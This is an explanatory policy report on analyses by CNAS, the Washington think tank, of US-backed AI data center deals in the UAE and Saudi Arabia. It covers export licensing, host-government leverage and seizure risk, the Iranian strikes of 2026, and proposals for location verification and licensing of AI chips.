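# CNAS analysts on the risks of frontier AI data centers in the Gulf states

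## The Gulf data center deals and the CNAS analysts who wrote about them

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialized chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. In 2024 and 2025, American technology companies, encouraged by two administrations, planned very large ones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Much of the debate in Washington was about whether China, which cannot legally buy the chips, would obtain them or gain the use of them. But the plans would also place a valuable American technology under the jurisdiction of two monarchies with their own interests. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote about both problems and about what the United States could ask for in return for the chips.

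### Why the chips need an American license

The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and in the field, "compute" means the chips together with the data centers that house them. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), by Janet Egan, is the main CNAS text on the Gulf deals and opens with the reasons compute matters. Developers need it to train a model, refine it afterwards and run it for users. "Reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, use still more compute for each reply. According to the figures Egan uses, the compute used to train notable models doubles roughly every five and a half months. The company xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs.

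The industry measures data centers in megawatts and gigawatts because their chips draw so much electricity. One gigawatt is about the output of a full-scale nuclear reactor. A frontier data center is large enough to train or run the most capable models of its time; anything smaller is "subfrontier". Egan bases her strategy on this distinction. She wants frontier sites in the United States and its closest allies, and subfrontier compute for partners elsewhere.

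Washington can influence where the chips go because so few companies make them. Nvidia, an American firm, holds about 90 percent of the market for data center GPUs, according to Egan. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to make them. Unlike model designs and training methods, which spread easily, chips are physical objects that a government can stop at the border.

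The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls. An exporter applies for a license, which BIS can refuse or grant with terms on security and on who may use the chips. The Biden administration introduced controls on AI chips for China in October 2022 and tightened them in 2023. By the time of the large Gulf deals, every sale of such chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia also needed the government's approval.

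Egan lists several limits to this power. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany control parts of the supply chain, so American controls work only as long as those governments cooperate. Smugglers took an estimated 140,000 GPUs into China in 2024. Still, a Gulf buyer had no real alternative to American chips in 2025. *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, published in the online law and policy journal Just Security, reports that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made about 200,000 of Huawei's leading AI chips in 2024, too few even for Chinese demand, and that the first announced deployment of Huawei AI chips abroad, in Malaysia, involved 3,000.

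### What the Gulf states offer, and what they want

The Gulf states have spare electricity, money and speed, which American developers lack at home. Egan reports that data centers in Virginia wait four to seven years for a grid connection, and new high-voltage lines can take a decade or more to win approval. The Emirati government can override its own permitting process, and the Saudi monarch can change a law within weeks if it obstructs the kingdom's plans. Egan also compares nuclear construction times, which average 8 years and 9 months in the UAE and 10 years and 5 months in the United States. That comparison is weaker evidence because the American average is based on two reactors at one plant in Georgia.

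The deals appeal to the two governments because they want economies that can outlast oil. In late 2024, researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, joined a delegation to the UAE. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* reports that government strategists there told them the country wants 20 percent of its non-oil output to come from AI by 2031. It also describes several Emirati leaders as "true believers" in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly everything. That claim deserves some caution because it comes from a single foreign official and the Emirati embassy helped arrange some of the delegation's meetings. The spending is easier to verify. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, became one of the first four equity funders of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion plan for data centers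 in the United States.

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan connects most of the Emirati side of the deals. He is the country's national security adviser, chairs its state-backed AI company, G42, and oversees a reported $1.5 trillion in sovereign wealth. Similarly, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns the AI company Humain, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs. In both countries, then, an American company's commercial partner is not separate from the government that regulates the deal. Egan thinks the Emirati leadership values compute for its own sake, while the Saudis treat it as one investment among several, alongside start-ups and training for a young population.

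Both countries also trade heavily with China. The UAE's non-oil trade with China was $82 billion in 2023, by its government's estimate. Saudi Arabia's total trade with China reached $107 billion that year. Huawei is the main supplier of Saudi Arabia's 5G network.

### Microsoft and G42, 2024

The first big deal was a private one, announced in April 2024. Microsoft said it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a board seat, and G42 agreed to move important parts of its operations to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The two companies also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement." *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that despite its name the agreement binds the companies and not the governments. Both governments helped negotiate it. Its text is not public, but press reports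 and Microsoft's own statements describe know-your-customer rules (duties to find out who is using the computing power) that exclude Chinese entities, financial penalties, and arbitration in London, which gives Microsoft a remedy outside Emirati courts.

G42 had already begun to cut its Chinese ties. A company representative told the CSIS delegation that it had scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion worth of Chinese hardware, though another conceded that much of the equipment had lost a good part of its value by then. Its shares in Chinese companies reportedly went to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees. In July 2024 the House Select Committee on China raised concerns about transferring American technology to G42, noting that the Emirati president had reportedly just discussed cooperation on AI in Beijing.

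The chips needed separate government approval, which Egan dates to December 2024 and Chavez to September, while the CSIS researchers say only late 2024. The dates may refer to different steps in one process. All agree that the license covered a facility that Microsoft itself operates, and according to Chavez, it came with limits on access and use. At that stage, the partners planned two 30-megawatt data centers and one 100-megawatt data center, for a total of 160 megawatts.

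### The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, in its last weeks, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided the world into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, and adversaries such as China and Russia could buy none. Companies in the large middle tier, which included the UAE and Saudi Arabia, could import limited quantities without a license, and more if they met security standards and gave up Chinese technology. American cloud companies could build abroad if they met those security standards and kept most of their AI compute in the United States. The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and required cloud providers to stop Chinese customers from training frontier models remotely on rented chips.

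Governments in the middle tier, including Poland, Israel and India, objected loudly to the rule. The UAE instead pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, which the White House announced in March 2025, days after Sheikh Tahnoon dined with President Trump. Adamson (2025), in *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy*, warned at the time that Abu Dhabi could use the pledge as leverage to win a better place under the rule or to get the rule repealed. On May 12, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

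The withdrawal removed the caps. But the older license requirement for the Gulf still stood, and in the same week BIS issued guidance that the Commerce Department had to approve the new deals, according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025). The repeal itself is open to some dispute. In a July 2026 letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, called the repeal an "attempted rescission" and pressed BIS on whether it still enforced the rule's worldwide license requirement.

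### The announcements of May 2025

President Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE that same week. In Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments announced a partnership centered on a 5-gigawatt AI campus, about thirty times the capacity that Microsoft and G42 had planned a year earlier. The first gigawatt is called Stargate UAE, and G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In return, G42 is to build or finance a matching facility in the United States for each one in the UAE.

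The best-known figure in the deal, 500,000 chips a year, comes from press reports rather than a published agreement. According to those reports, the UAE could import that many of Nvidia's most advanced chips each year through 2027, and perhaps until 2030, with 20 percent going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the country. Contributors to Just Security estimated that the finished campus could hold up to 2.5 million chips, when the largest existing cluster had 200,000. Filling it would take five years at the reported rate.

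The 20 percent figure can mislead because it describes who would receive the chips and has little bearing on who would control the site. According to Chavez, G42 is to own and fund the Stargate site, while OpenAI and other American firms run the models and cloud services inside it. If that holds for the whole campus, the other 80 percent of the chips would also be in the UAE, in buildings owned by a company under the country's national security adviser. Just Security's contributors saw the same possibility in 2025 but could not yet tell whether the Americans would own or rent their share of the cluster.

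The Saudi deals were separate company agreements, not part of a single overall agreement. Humain, which the kingdom had launched just before Trump arrived, ordered 18,000 Nvidia chips as a first installment for a 500-megawatt site, and spoke of several hundred thousand within five years. It also reached a 500-megawatt agreement with Nvidia's competitor AMD. Humain and Amazon's cloud division announced a joint investment of more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone" that Amazon would operate. Humain's chief executive talked of 6.6 gigawatts by 2034. The first order was small by comparison. At the density that Just Security's contributors assumed for Abu Dhabi, 18,000 chips would need about 36 megawatts, less than a tenth of the Nvidia site's planned capacity.

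Eight Democratic senators called the announcements "a breathtaking rollback of export control restrictions" in a letter covered by Export Compliance Daily's *More Democratic Lawmakers Criticize US AI Deals With UAE Saudis* (2025). In practice, very little had happened. The table shows where each project stood in October 2025, according to Chavez.

| Project | What the parties announced | Export license by October 2025 |
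|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, UAE (April 2024) | $1.5 billion investment; Microsoft runs its cloud inside G42 data centers | Yes, for a facility that Microsoft operates |
| Abu Dhabi campus, UAE (May 2025) | 5 gigawatts, the first of them Stargate UAE; a reported 500,000 chips a year for the country | None; security terms still under negotiation |
| Nvidia and Humain, Saudi Arabia (May 2025) | 18,000 chips for a 500-megawatt site | None made public |
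| Amazon and Humain, Saudi Arabia (May 2025) | More than $5 billion for an "AI Zone" | None made public |

"Even then, the chips did not flow," according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*. In November 2025, the Commerce Department gave G42 and Humain their first approval, for up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (Soliman 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*). That is at most 7 percent of what the UAE alone was supposed to receive in a year. The CNAS analysts who wrote about the deals in mid-2025 were therefore discussing plans, with terms the governments had not yet settled.

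### CNAS and its authors

CNAS publishes research on defense, technology and economic policy. It takes no institutional positions, and its publications carry a notice that they reflect "the views of their authors alone". It says it does not lobby, keeps sole editorial control and lists its donors every year. In her report, Egan acknowledges support from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has long funded work on the risks of advanced AI. Egan came to CNAS from the Australian prime minister's department, where she worked on technology security and supply chains.

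Five texts matter here:

- *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), January 8, 2024, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, which CNAS (2024) released with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It proposes security features on AI chips that would let governments verify or limit how owners use them.
- *A Fight Among China Hawks Could Imperil U.S. AI Dominance* (2024), October 23, 2024, a *Newsweek* commentary whose authors write as "we". It favors the Microsoft–G42 deal, as a way to keep China from dominating the field.
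- *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, December 11, 2024, a working paper by Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri that CNAS (2024) presented as a more targeted answer to chip smuggling than export controls alone.
- An interview with Egan in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, from late May 2025. She gives her first reactions to the Gulf announcements and the safeguards she would want.
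- *Global Compute and National Security*, July 29, 2025, by Egan. It makes the case for partnership with the UAE and Saudi Arabia under security conditions, as part of a wider plan for exporting American AI.

The two papers on chip security are about hardware and export controls in general. Egan wrote two of the three texts directly about the Gulf deals, so what might be taken as the think tank's view of the Emirati and Saudi projects is largely hers. Web searches found no congressional testimony on Gulf compute from 2024 or 2025 by Egan, Chilukuri or their colleagues Emily Kilcrease, Geoffrey Gertz and Bill Drexel, but the searches did not cover Congress's own hearing records.

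## What power a host government gains: leverage, coercion and seizure

A data center in Abu Dhabi runs on Emirati electricity and under Emirati permits, whoever owns the chips inside it. The government could use that position in four quite different ways:

- It could bargain. American companies with billions of dollars invested in the country want good relations with its rulers, and so does Washington. The government can ask for arms, looser export rules or diplomatic support without threatening anyone.
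- It could coerce, by threatening to cut the power or revoke a permit unless the operator or the US government gives way.
- It could seize the site, taking physical or legal control against the operator's will.
- It could outgrow its partner. A country with enough chips and engineers might stop needing American help, without breaking any contract.

Egan mostly worries that the Gulf states will outgrow the United States. She asks what would follow if the UAE overtook America in compute and "no longer requires U.S. partnerships." An Emirati writer describes a similar ambition in the Washington Examiner's *America holds the chips*, saying the country wants to produce compute as well as buy it, and to rent it to the whole region. The writer calls this the UAE's most ambitious bet and the one most likely to fail. A complete break with the United States is hard to imagine while the UAE makes no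 advanced chips of its own.

### Egan's case for keeping the largest sites at home

Egan gives three reasons for keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies. She argues that the largest chip clusters produce the most consequential AI capabilities, and that power shortages and slow permitting hold back American construction, while Gulf rulers can override such obstacles. She also argues that both Gulf governments hedge between Washington and Beijing.

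Her argument that large clusters matter relies on scaling laws, the finding that training with more computation improves a model by a predictable amount. She also thinks the advantage compounds, because a developer with more compute can run more experiments, generate more artificial training data and use its newest model, before outsiders have access to it, to help build the next one.

But Egan also cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every eight months. At that rate, a developer with an eighth of the leader's compute could match today's best model in two years. A lead in compute therefore gives a temporary advantage. Egan accepts this but answers that the leader will have better models by then.

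A bigger difficulty is that Egan never says how large a site must be to count as frontier. She cites a forecast from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that training a leading model will probably take 5 gigawatts as early as 2030. The Abu Dhabi campus has the same planned capacity, and Egan wants the United States to keep working with the UAE on data centers, under safeguards. By that forecast, the finished campus could be a frontier site. Her rule can hold only if American sites grow well past 5 gigawatts first, or if the safeguards limit what anyone may train at the campus.

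The evidence on American data center construction was mixed by 2026. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) rates the United States' "time to power" among the fastest in the world. American developers are also quicker than most foreign competitors to build power plants next to their data centers. But some counties have stopped new data center construction, and bills for statewide moratoriums are advancing. According to AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026), Silicon Valley is exploring whether to move some of its compute abroad. The bottleneck Egan described still exists, but local politics now accounts for more of it.

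Construction started quickly in the UAE, where work on the first gigawatt began in 2025 and the first 200 megawatts were due to open in 2026. The project's problems came from outside the Emirati permitting system. According to Just Security, Iranian attacks made building dangerous, and disputes inside the Trump administration delayed the chips.

Egan told The Cipher Brief in May 2025 that the two Gulf governments can "override legislation overnight." She was warning that they might outbuild the United States, but American operators also have reason to fear coercion by rulers who can impose legal obstacles as quickly as they remove them.

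The claim about hedging is stronger for Saudi Arabia, which Egan writes has not pretended to give up Chinese technology. The Emirati record is more mixed. G42 cut its ties with Huawei in December 2023, according to INSS, an Israeli research institute, and the UAE has long hosted significant American forces. But G42's Chinese shareholdings reportedly went to another fund under the same sheikh. Hedging makes it more likely that China gets some use of the chips and that a Gulf state eventually does without American partners, but it makes seizure less likely, because a government that took an American site could then turn only to China.

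### Pine Gap and the question of trust

Egan writes that the "closest allies" could host frontier sites, meaning Australia and the United Kingdom, which belong to the AUKUS security partnership with the United States. She argues that frontier training may produce unexpected and dangerous capabilities, which only a very trusted government should be in a position to discover or handle.

Egan's model is Pine Gap, a top-secret base in the Australian desert that the US and Australia established by treaty in 1966. The US government maintains and operates it, with staff from both countries. Egan suggests that a remote site built to American security standards could house frontier compute in the same way.

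The Abu Dhabi campus has little in common with that. G42 leads the project, and the security terms were still unsettled when Egan wrote. Her decision to limit herself to two allies implies that some of the risk lies with the host government itself, and that contracts and inspections cannot remove it.

Egan's rule also has a drawback, because the hosts she trusts most lack much of what makes the Gulf attractive. She admits that Britain has high energy costs, permitting delays and local opposition, and that Australian solar and wind power would need large batteries to supply a training run steadily.

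### Coercion, and who depends on whom

Egan's section on coercion argues that countries relying on Chinese AI infrastructure would be more exposed to pressure from Beijing. She does not discuss a host government pressuring an American operator, and she does not analyze seizure. This is a serious gap, because her report recommends building in two monarchies where the ruler can rewrite the law.

One analyst's examples from China show how a government can disguise political punishment as a technical measure. After the Norwegian Nobel Committee honored a Chinese dissident in 2010, Beijing restricted Norwegian salmon, citing contamination. Norway's share of China's salmon imports fell from about 90 percent to under 30 percent in three years. In 2020 China banned Australian rock lobster, citing heavy metals, after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. A host government could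 do the same to a data center by blaming a power cut on the grid, or a closure on a safety inspection, and the operator would struggle to prove otherwise. The comparison is limited because China could buy its seafood elsewhere, while a Gulf government would be punishing the suppliers of chips that it cannot easily replace.

Egan also argues that compute is "sticky" because once a country has built its data centers around one supplier's chips, replacing them costs too much. She counts this as an American advantage, but the same costs also tie American companies to the host. Brookings warned in 2026 that if much of the US AI industry came to depend on foreign sites, moving out would be expensive, and host states could use that dependence in a diplomatic dispute or a crisis.

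Commentators disagreed about which side would have more leverage. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* said the United States could use the deals to tie the Gulf states to the American technology system and steer their capital toward American AI. ChinaTalk's newsletter piece *About That AI Middle East Deal* conceded that the two countries might, "for reasons I do not understand," be allies who would never use the sites as leverage.

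Before delivery, Washington controls the chips and can set terms. Its position weakens afterwards because exported chips are not coming back anytime soon, as Georgia Adamson of CSIS told The Cipher Brief. By July 2026, Arab News' *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy* (2026) listed AI infrastructure alongside oil, shipping lanes and military bases among the reasons the Gulf matters to the United States. Ordinary bargaining power of this kind is the most likely result of hosting, and no safeguard on the chips would prevent it.

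### What a seizure would yield

Under the reported terms for the UAE, G42 would get 100,000 chips a year and American operators would get 400,000. The Americans would normally decide who uses their share, but all 500,000 chips would be on Emirati soil. If the government seized the American share, it would control five times as many chips as the terms allot to G42. A seizure after two years of deliveries would give it roughly a million chips, five times as many as in the cluster xAI used to train Grok 4.

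A host government that seized a data center would hold its chips, its cooling and power equipment, and any customer data or model weights the operator had failed to encrypt or erase. The weights could be worth more than the hardware, because a copy of a leading model would still be useful if the chips failed.

A government that seized the chips would lose all future deliveries, along with Nvidia's repairs, spare parts and software updates. It would also put American military protection at risk, and Washington could freeze its assets in the United States. Egan counts about $7 billion for the Stargate project and $12.5 billion for energy to supply American data centers, and G42's promised American facilities would add to that. If the chips needed operating licenses, digital keys that expire unless renewed, the seized hardware might soon stop working.

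A government would gain more by seizing the site later. If it did so after one year, it would gain 400,000 chips but lose G42's 100,000 a year, so it would be worse off after four years. If it waited three years, it would gain 1.2 million chips for the same annual loss and stay ahead for twelve years. The real periods would be much shorter, because chips age fast and the calculation leaves out all other losses. Still, the stock of chips grows with each delivery, while the annual loss stays the same and ends when the agreement does. The danger of seizure would be greatest when many chips were in place and few more were due.

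The UAE was far from that point in November 2025, when the first approval for G42 and Humain covered up to 35,000 chips, according to Soliman. Seizure looks like a poor choice, even at full scale, for a government that depends on American protection. Threatening seizure would carry less risk, and only hinting at it would carry even less.

### Would conditions push the Gulf toward China?

The usual objection to strict terms is that the Gulf states will buy from China instead. The October 2024 *Newsweek* commentary, which CNAS carries on its website, reflects an early version of this worry. It responded to reports that the Commerce Department might restrict chip exports to the UAE and other countries, and that officials were reviewing Microsoft's licenses for the G42 deal.

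They describe a split among officials who all wanted to contain China. One group, led by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, believed the United States had to give foreign partners its AI technology to keep China from dominating the field. Raimondo had a personal stake because she had partly brokered the Microsoft deal, according to Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024). The *Newsweek* article takes this group's side, arguing that "rolling the dice now" on partnerships like G42 could be critical to American dominance.

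They compare the policy with American investment in the Lobito Corridor, an African project meant to keep copper under Western control. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because in Africa the United States is trying to secure access to a scarce resource that is already abroad, whereas in Abu Dhabi it supplies the scarce resource and places it under another government's jurisdiction. They do acknowledge, in the phrase about dice, that the partnership is a gamble.

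Egan agrees that the United States should sell, but disagrees that conditions would drive buyers away. She replied in 2025 that China could not meet even its own demand for AI chips, and that some analysts put its hardware at least four years behind. She added that China had not yet shown it could make competitive AI chips in large numbers, and that TSMC in Taiwan had reportedly made many of Huawei's leading chips.

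Two other facts in Egan's report weaken her reply. Huawei illegally obtained more than 2.9 million chips from TSMC through a shell company, which would be enough for a few showcase exports if Beijing were willing to leave Chinese developers short. She also writes that China's earlier sales of telecommunications equipment show that countries will accept inferior technology when better technology is too expensive or hard to get. Her reply is therefore about the near term, and she advises Washington to keep checking what China can supply.

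Events since then are consistent with Egan's view but don't prove it. American chips arrived late and Emirati leaders grew frustrated, yet the Abu Dhabi campus kept its American partners. In July 2026 the Commerce Department lifted most of the restrictions on the UAE, which removed much of the country's reason to seek other suppliers. Saudi Arabia is now the better test of her view because it never claimed to have left Chinese suppliers. Egan's evidence is too old to show whether China could fill a large Gulf order in late 2026, which depends on China's current output.

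Besides China, the Gulf's own technology companies could be an alternative. Essaid suggested in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity for the Gulf* (November 2026) that turmoil at Nvidia and uncertainty about American policy could give these companies an edge.

### The Iranian strikes of 2026

Egan does not discuss the danger of a military attack in her chapters on the UAE and Saudi Arabia. She does raise physical safety for Australia, whose remote sites she describes as safe from most threats.

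After the war with Iran began in February 2026, Iran answered American and Israeli airstrikes by firing on Gulf neighbors that host American forces. On March 1, drones damaged three Amazon data centers, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed structural damage and power loss, and its fire suppression systems added water damage. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still not back to normal in September, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

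In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location on a map. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had come under attack. The American presence might discourage the UAE from seizing a data center, but it also gave Iran a reason to target one.

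Reuters's sources said the UAE was revising its plans. The first gigawatt would probably go ahead on the original site with added protection. The rest would be spread around the country, with some underground and the most sensitive data perhaps inside mountains. Officials were also considering missile interceptors and jamming equipment. G42 said the work was progressing as planned, and Reuters could not establish how close the new design was to approval. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reported that Saudi Arabia's Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors and still planned more than 6 gigawatts.

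The Brookings paper, published in August with funding from Google's philanthropic arm, expresses doubt that hardening can reliably stop long attacks by cheap drones and notes that no agreement with a host state can guarantee a building's physical safety. The United States might also have to take on new defense commitments to protect the sites, according to the paper. Such commitments would benefit a Gulf government, because hosting American compute would give Washington another reason to defend the country.

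The paper examines which kinds of work can go to which countries, and on what conditions, and does not conclude that frontier sites must stay at home. Systems that answer users' questions benefit from being near those users, so there is a practical case for some compute in the Gulf. Training depends much less on location, and the main reasons to do it there are cheap power, fast approval and Emirati or Saudi money. Brookings also treats running models for AI research as sensitive, although this involves no training. Dividing the problem by type of work is more useful than Egan's approach, which depends mainly on the size of the site.

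Under the new Emirati plan, ten data centers of 500 megawatts each might all count as subfrontier by 2030, yet together they could hold as many chips as the original campus. Spreading the chips out would make them harder for Iran to destroy, but the Emirati government would have the same power over all of them.

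## Chip security: location verification and on-chip governance

Researchers proposed most security features for AI chips to counter diversion, the movement of exported chips to a country or user that the export license does not allow. In a seizure, the chips stay where they are, but control of the building changes. The anti-smuggling features closest to being ready do little against seizure.

### Smuggling to China

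Smuggling has probably been extensive enough to undermine American export controls significantly, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a CNAS working paper from June 2025. Egan cites an estimate that 140,000 GPUs were smuggled into China in 2024, more than the 100,000 chips a year that G42 would get under the reported Emirati terms. She writes that a single smuggled shipment was worth almost twice BIS's enforcement budget of $57 million, and her chart includes a larger one, of 4,800 Nvidia H100 chips, for which Chinese buyers paid $230 million.

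A bigger budget would solve only part of the problem. Exporters screen buyers against an official blacklist, but Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri point out in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) that a smuggler can register a new company within days, while officials may need years to investigate it and add it to the list. In one reported case, a smuggler ordered 2,400 chips through a Malaysian shell company and put them in a local data center to satisfy inspectors before shipping them to China. Once chips are abroad, neither the exporter nor BIS can reliably tell who has them.

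The same paper cites 2023 research that lists the UAE and Saudi Arabia among the ten places with the highest risk of chip re-export to China, though with substantial uncertainty. Smaller buyers and resellers in the Gulf are probably a greater worry than the giant campuses because they are harder to watch. Microsoft or Oracle would notice if racks went missing from a site it ran.

### How location verification works

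The most developed proposal uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe the procedure:

1. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge over the internet.
2. The chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip has.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip answered, and measures how long the reply took.
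4. The delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. Several landmarks together narrow down the area.

The chip's distance from a landmark can be at most *c* × *t* / 2, where *t* is the signal's round-trip time and *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If a landmark in Abu Dhabi gets a reply after 2 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 600 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 300 kilometers. If someone had moved the chip to southern China, about 6,000 kilometers away, the signal would have to travel 12,000 kilometers, and a reply would take at least 40 milliseconds. Internet signals travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, which would tighten these limits to 200 kilometers and 60 milliseconds.

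The check is easier in the Gulf than in Southeast Asia because China is farther away. The nearest point of China is more than 2,300 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, so a reply in under 15 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in China. Confirming that a chip is in the UAE rather than a neighboring country is harder, because a 300-kilometer circle around Abu Dhabi includes part of the Iranian coast.

A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location than a fast one, because congestion or a roundabout route can delay a signal from a chip that has never moved. A regulator would therefore have to treat the delay as a reason to investigate. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite positioning would be far more precise, but that it is easier to falsify and its signals often cannot get through a data center's walls.

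Estimates of the method's value have become more cautious. In 2024, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and would locate a chip to within roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometers. Egan recommended the technology in 2025 but wanted more development and testing before companies built it into commercial chips. In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen called the cost "feasible but non-trivial" in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*. They think the checks would produce useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. They would pair it with physical inspections.

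Two problems with location verification are likely to be worse in the Gulf. First, some operators cut their most sensitive data centers off from the internet, and a chip with no connection cannot respond to a landmark server. The UAE's reported plan to put sensitive data inside mountains might lead to such sites. Second, the Iranian strikes raise the possibility that drones could knock out a data center. Thousands of chips would then stop responding at once, and only an inspector could establish whether they had burned or been taken out of the country.

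Location checks also don't identify who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Abu Dhabi over the internet without moving any chips, so know-your-customer rules have to cover remote access.

### The design in *Secure, Governable Chips*

A location check can tell a regulator that a chip has moved, but it can't stop the chip from working. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed hardware that could also enforce rules. Every high-end data center chip would have a security module, a dedicated component that checks whether the chip is running valid, current firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware). Where the rules require an operating license, the module would check that too. If either check failed, it would block the chip from operating.

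The module would also support remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify what a chip is running. The evidence comes from a protected area of the processor called a trusted execution environment. A developer could use attestation to prove how much computation a training run used without handing over the model or the data. Much of this technology already exists. Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, and iPhones use similar hardware to block unauthorized apps.

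O'Gara and colleagues describe a version of an operating license in which the issuer signs a digital file that allows one particular chip to perform a fixed amount of computation. A meter on the chip counts down the remaining amount, and when it reaches zero, the chip slows or stops until its operator obtains another file. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a RAND scheme in which an unlicensed chip would fall to 1 percent of its normal performance.

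All of this depends on stopping the owner from altering the hardware. Tampering with a "tamper-evident" chip leaves lasting marks that an inspector can find, while a "tamper-proof" chip defeats the attempt. Aarne, Fist and Withers wanted to start with tamper evidence and work toward tamper-proofing, which would make inspections less necessary. How much protection a chip needs depends on the attacker, and they distinguish three settings:

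- **Minimally adversarial:** the attacker spends little and is very anxious to avoid discovery.
- **Covertly adversarial:** the attacker will spend substantial sums but still wants to keep the attempt secret.
- **Openly adversarial:** the attacker will spend very large sums and does not care who finds out.

An American cloud company in Abu Dhabi would normally be minimally adversarial, because its export licenses are at stake. A smuggling ring is covertly adversarial, and so is a host government that wants to look inside a data center without losing the partnership. If that government seized the data center, it would be openly adversarial.

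The three authors estimated that leading chip companies could develop adequate protection in 18 months to 4 years. Ansari, citing their report, adds that the new chips would need another four years to become sufficiently widespread. Even if the companies had started in January 2024, the chips would not reach that point until between mid-2029 and early 2032. The reported Emirati deliveries run through 2027, or perhaps 2030, so many of those chips would arrive before hardened designs were common. In April 2026, Ansari still listed hardware off-switches as needing research and development.

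*Secure, Governable Chips* includes a stopgap for exports to places with a high risk of diversion. A firmware update could add an early form of operating license, linked to the terms of the export license. This would be quicker than redesigning the chip but easier to defeat.

### The later CNAS paper

Fist, Burga and Chilukuri turned these ideas into a shorter proposal for policymakers in December 2024. They thought the government could introduce country-level location checks immediately, but that the more ambitious features needed further research. To get chip companies to fund the work, they suggested that BIS keep its presumption of approval for exports to the UAE and similar countries if the chips had secure location verification, and presume denial if they did not. Nvidia would then lose sales if it left the feature out.

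Their paper also covers "bandwidth bottlenecking," which would limit how many chips can exchange data at high speed. A buyer could still run AI models on the chips but could not link enough of them to train a frontier model. In principle, this could keep frontier training out of the Gulf, as Egan wants, however many gigawatts a site there uses.

This limit would be hard to apply to the Abu Dhabi campus. The American companies there may want large clusters, and developers are learning to train models on chips with slow connections between them. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet links. Those models are far smaller than the leading ones, but the trend weakens the case for a limit that would take years to build into hardware. The Emirati plan to spread the campus over several sites would also give its operators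 a reason to adopt these training methods.

### What the features would do at a seized data center

If the Emirati government took over the campus, every chip would still pass its location check. The check would matter only if someone tried to move the chips to China. Tamper evidence would be almost useless, because it works by exposing an attacker who wants to stay hidden. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for verifying international agreements, where inspectors visit and states want to look compliant, but a government that had expelled the operator would not admit inspectors.

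An operating license is more promising, but much depends on how long it lasts. Suppose the campus held a million chips with 30-day licenses, all just renewed. A determined government with its own engineers could still run them for a month, which is as much chip time as five months on xAI's 200,000-chip cluster, even before allowing for faster chips. Weekly licenses would reduce that to 35 days on the same cluster.

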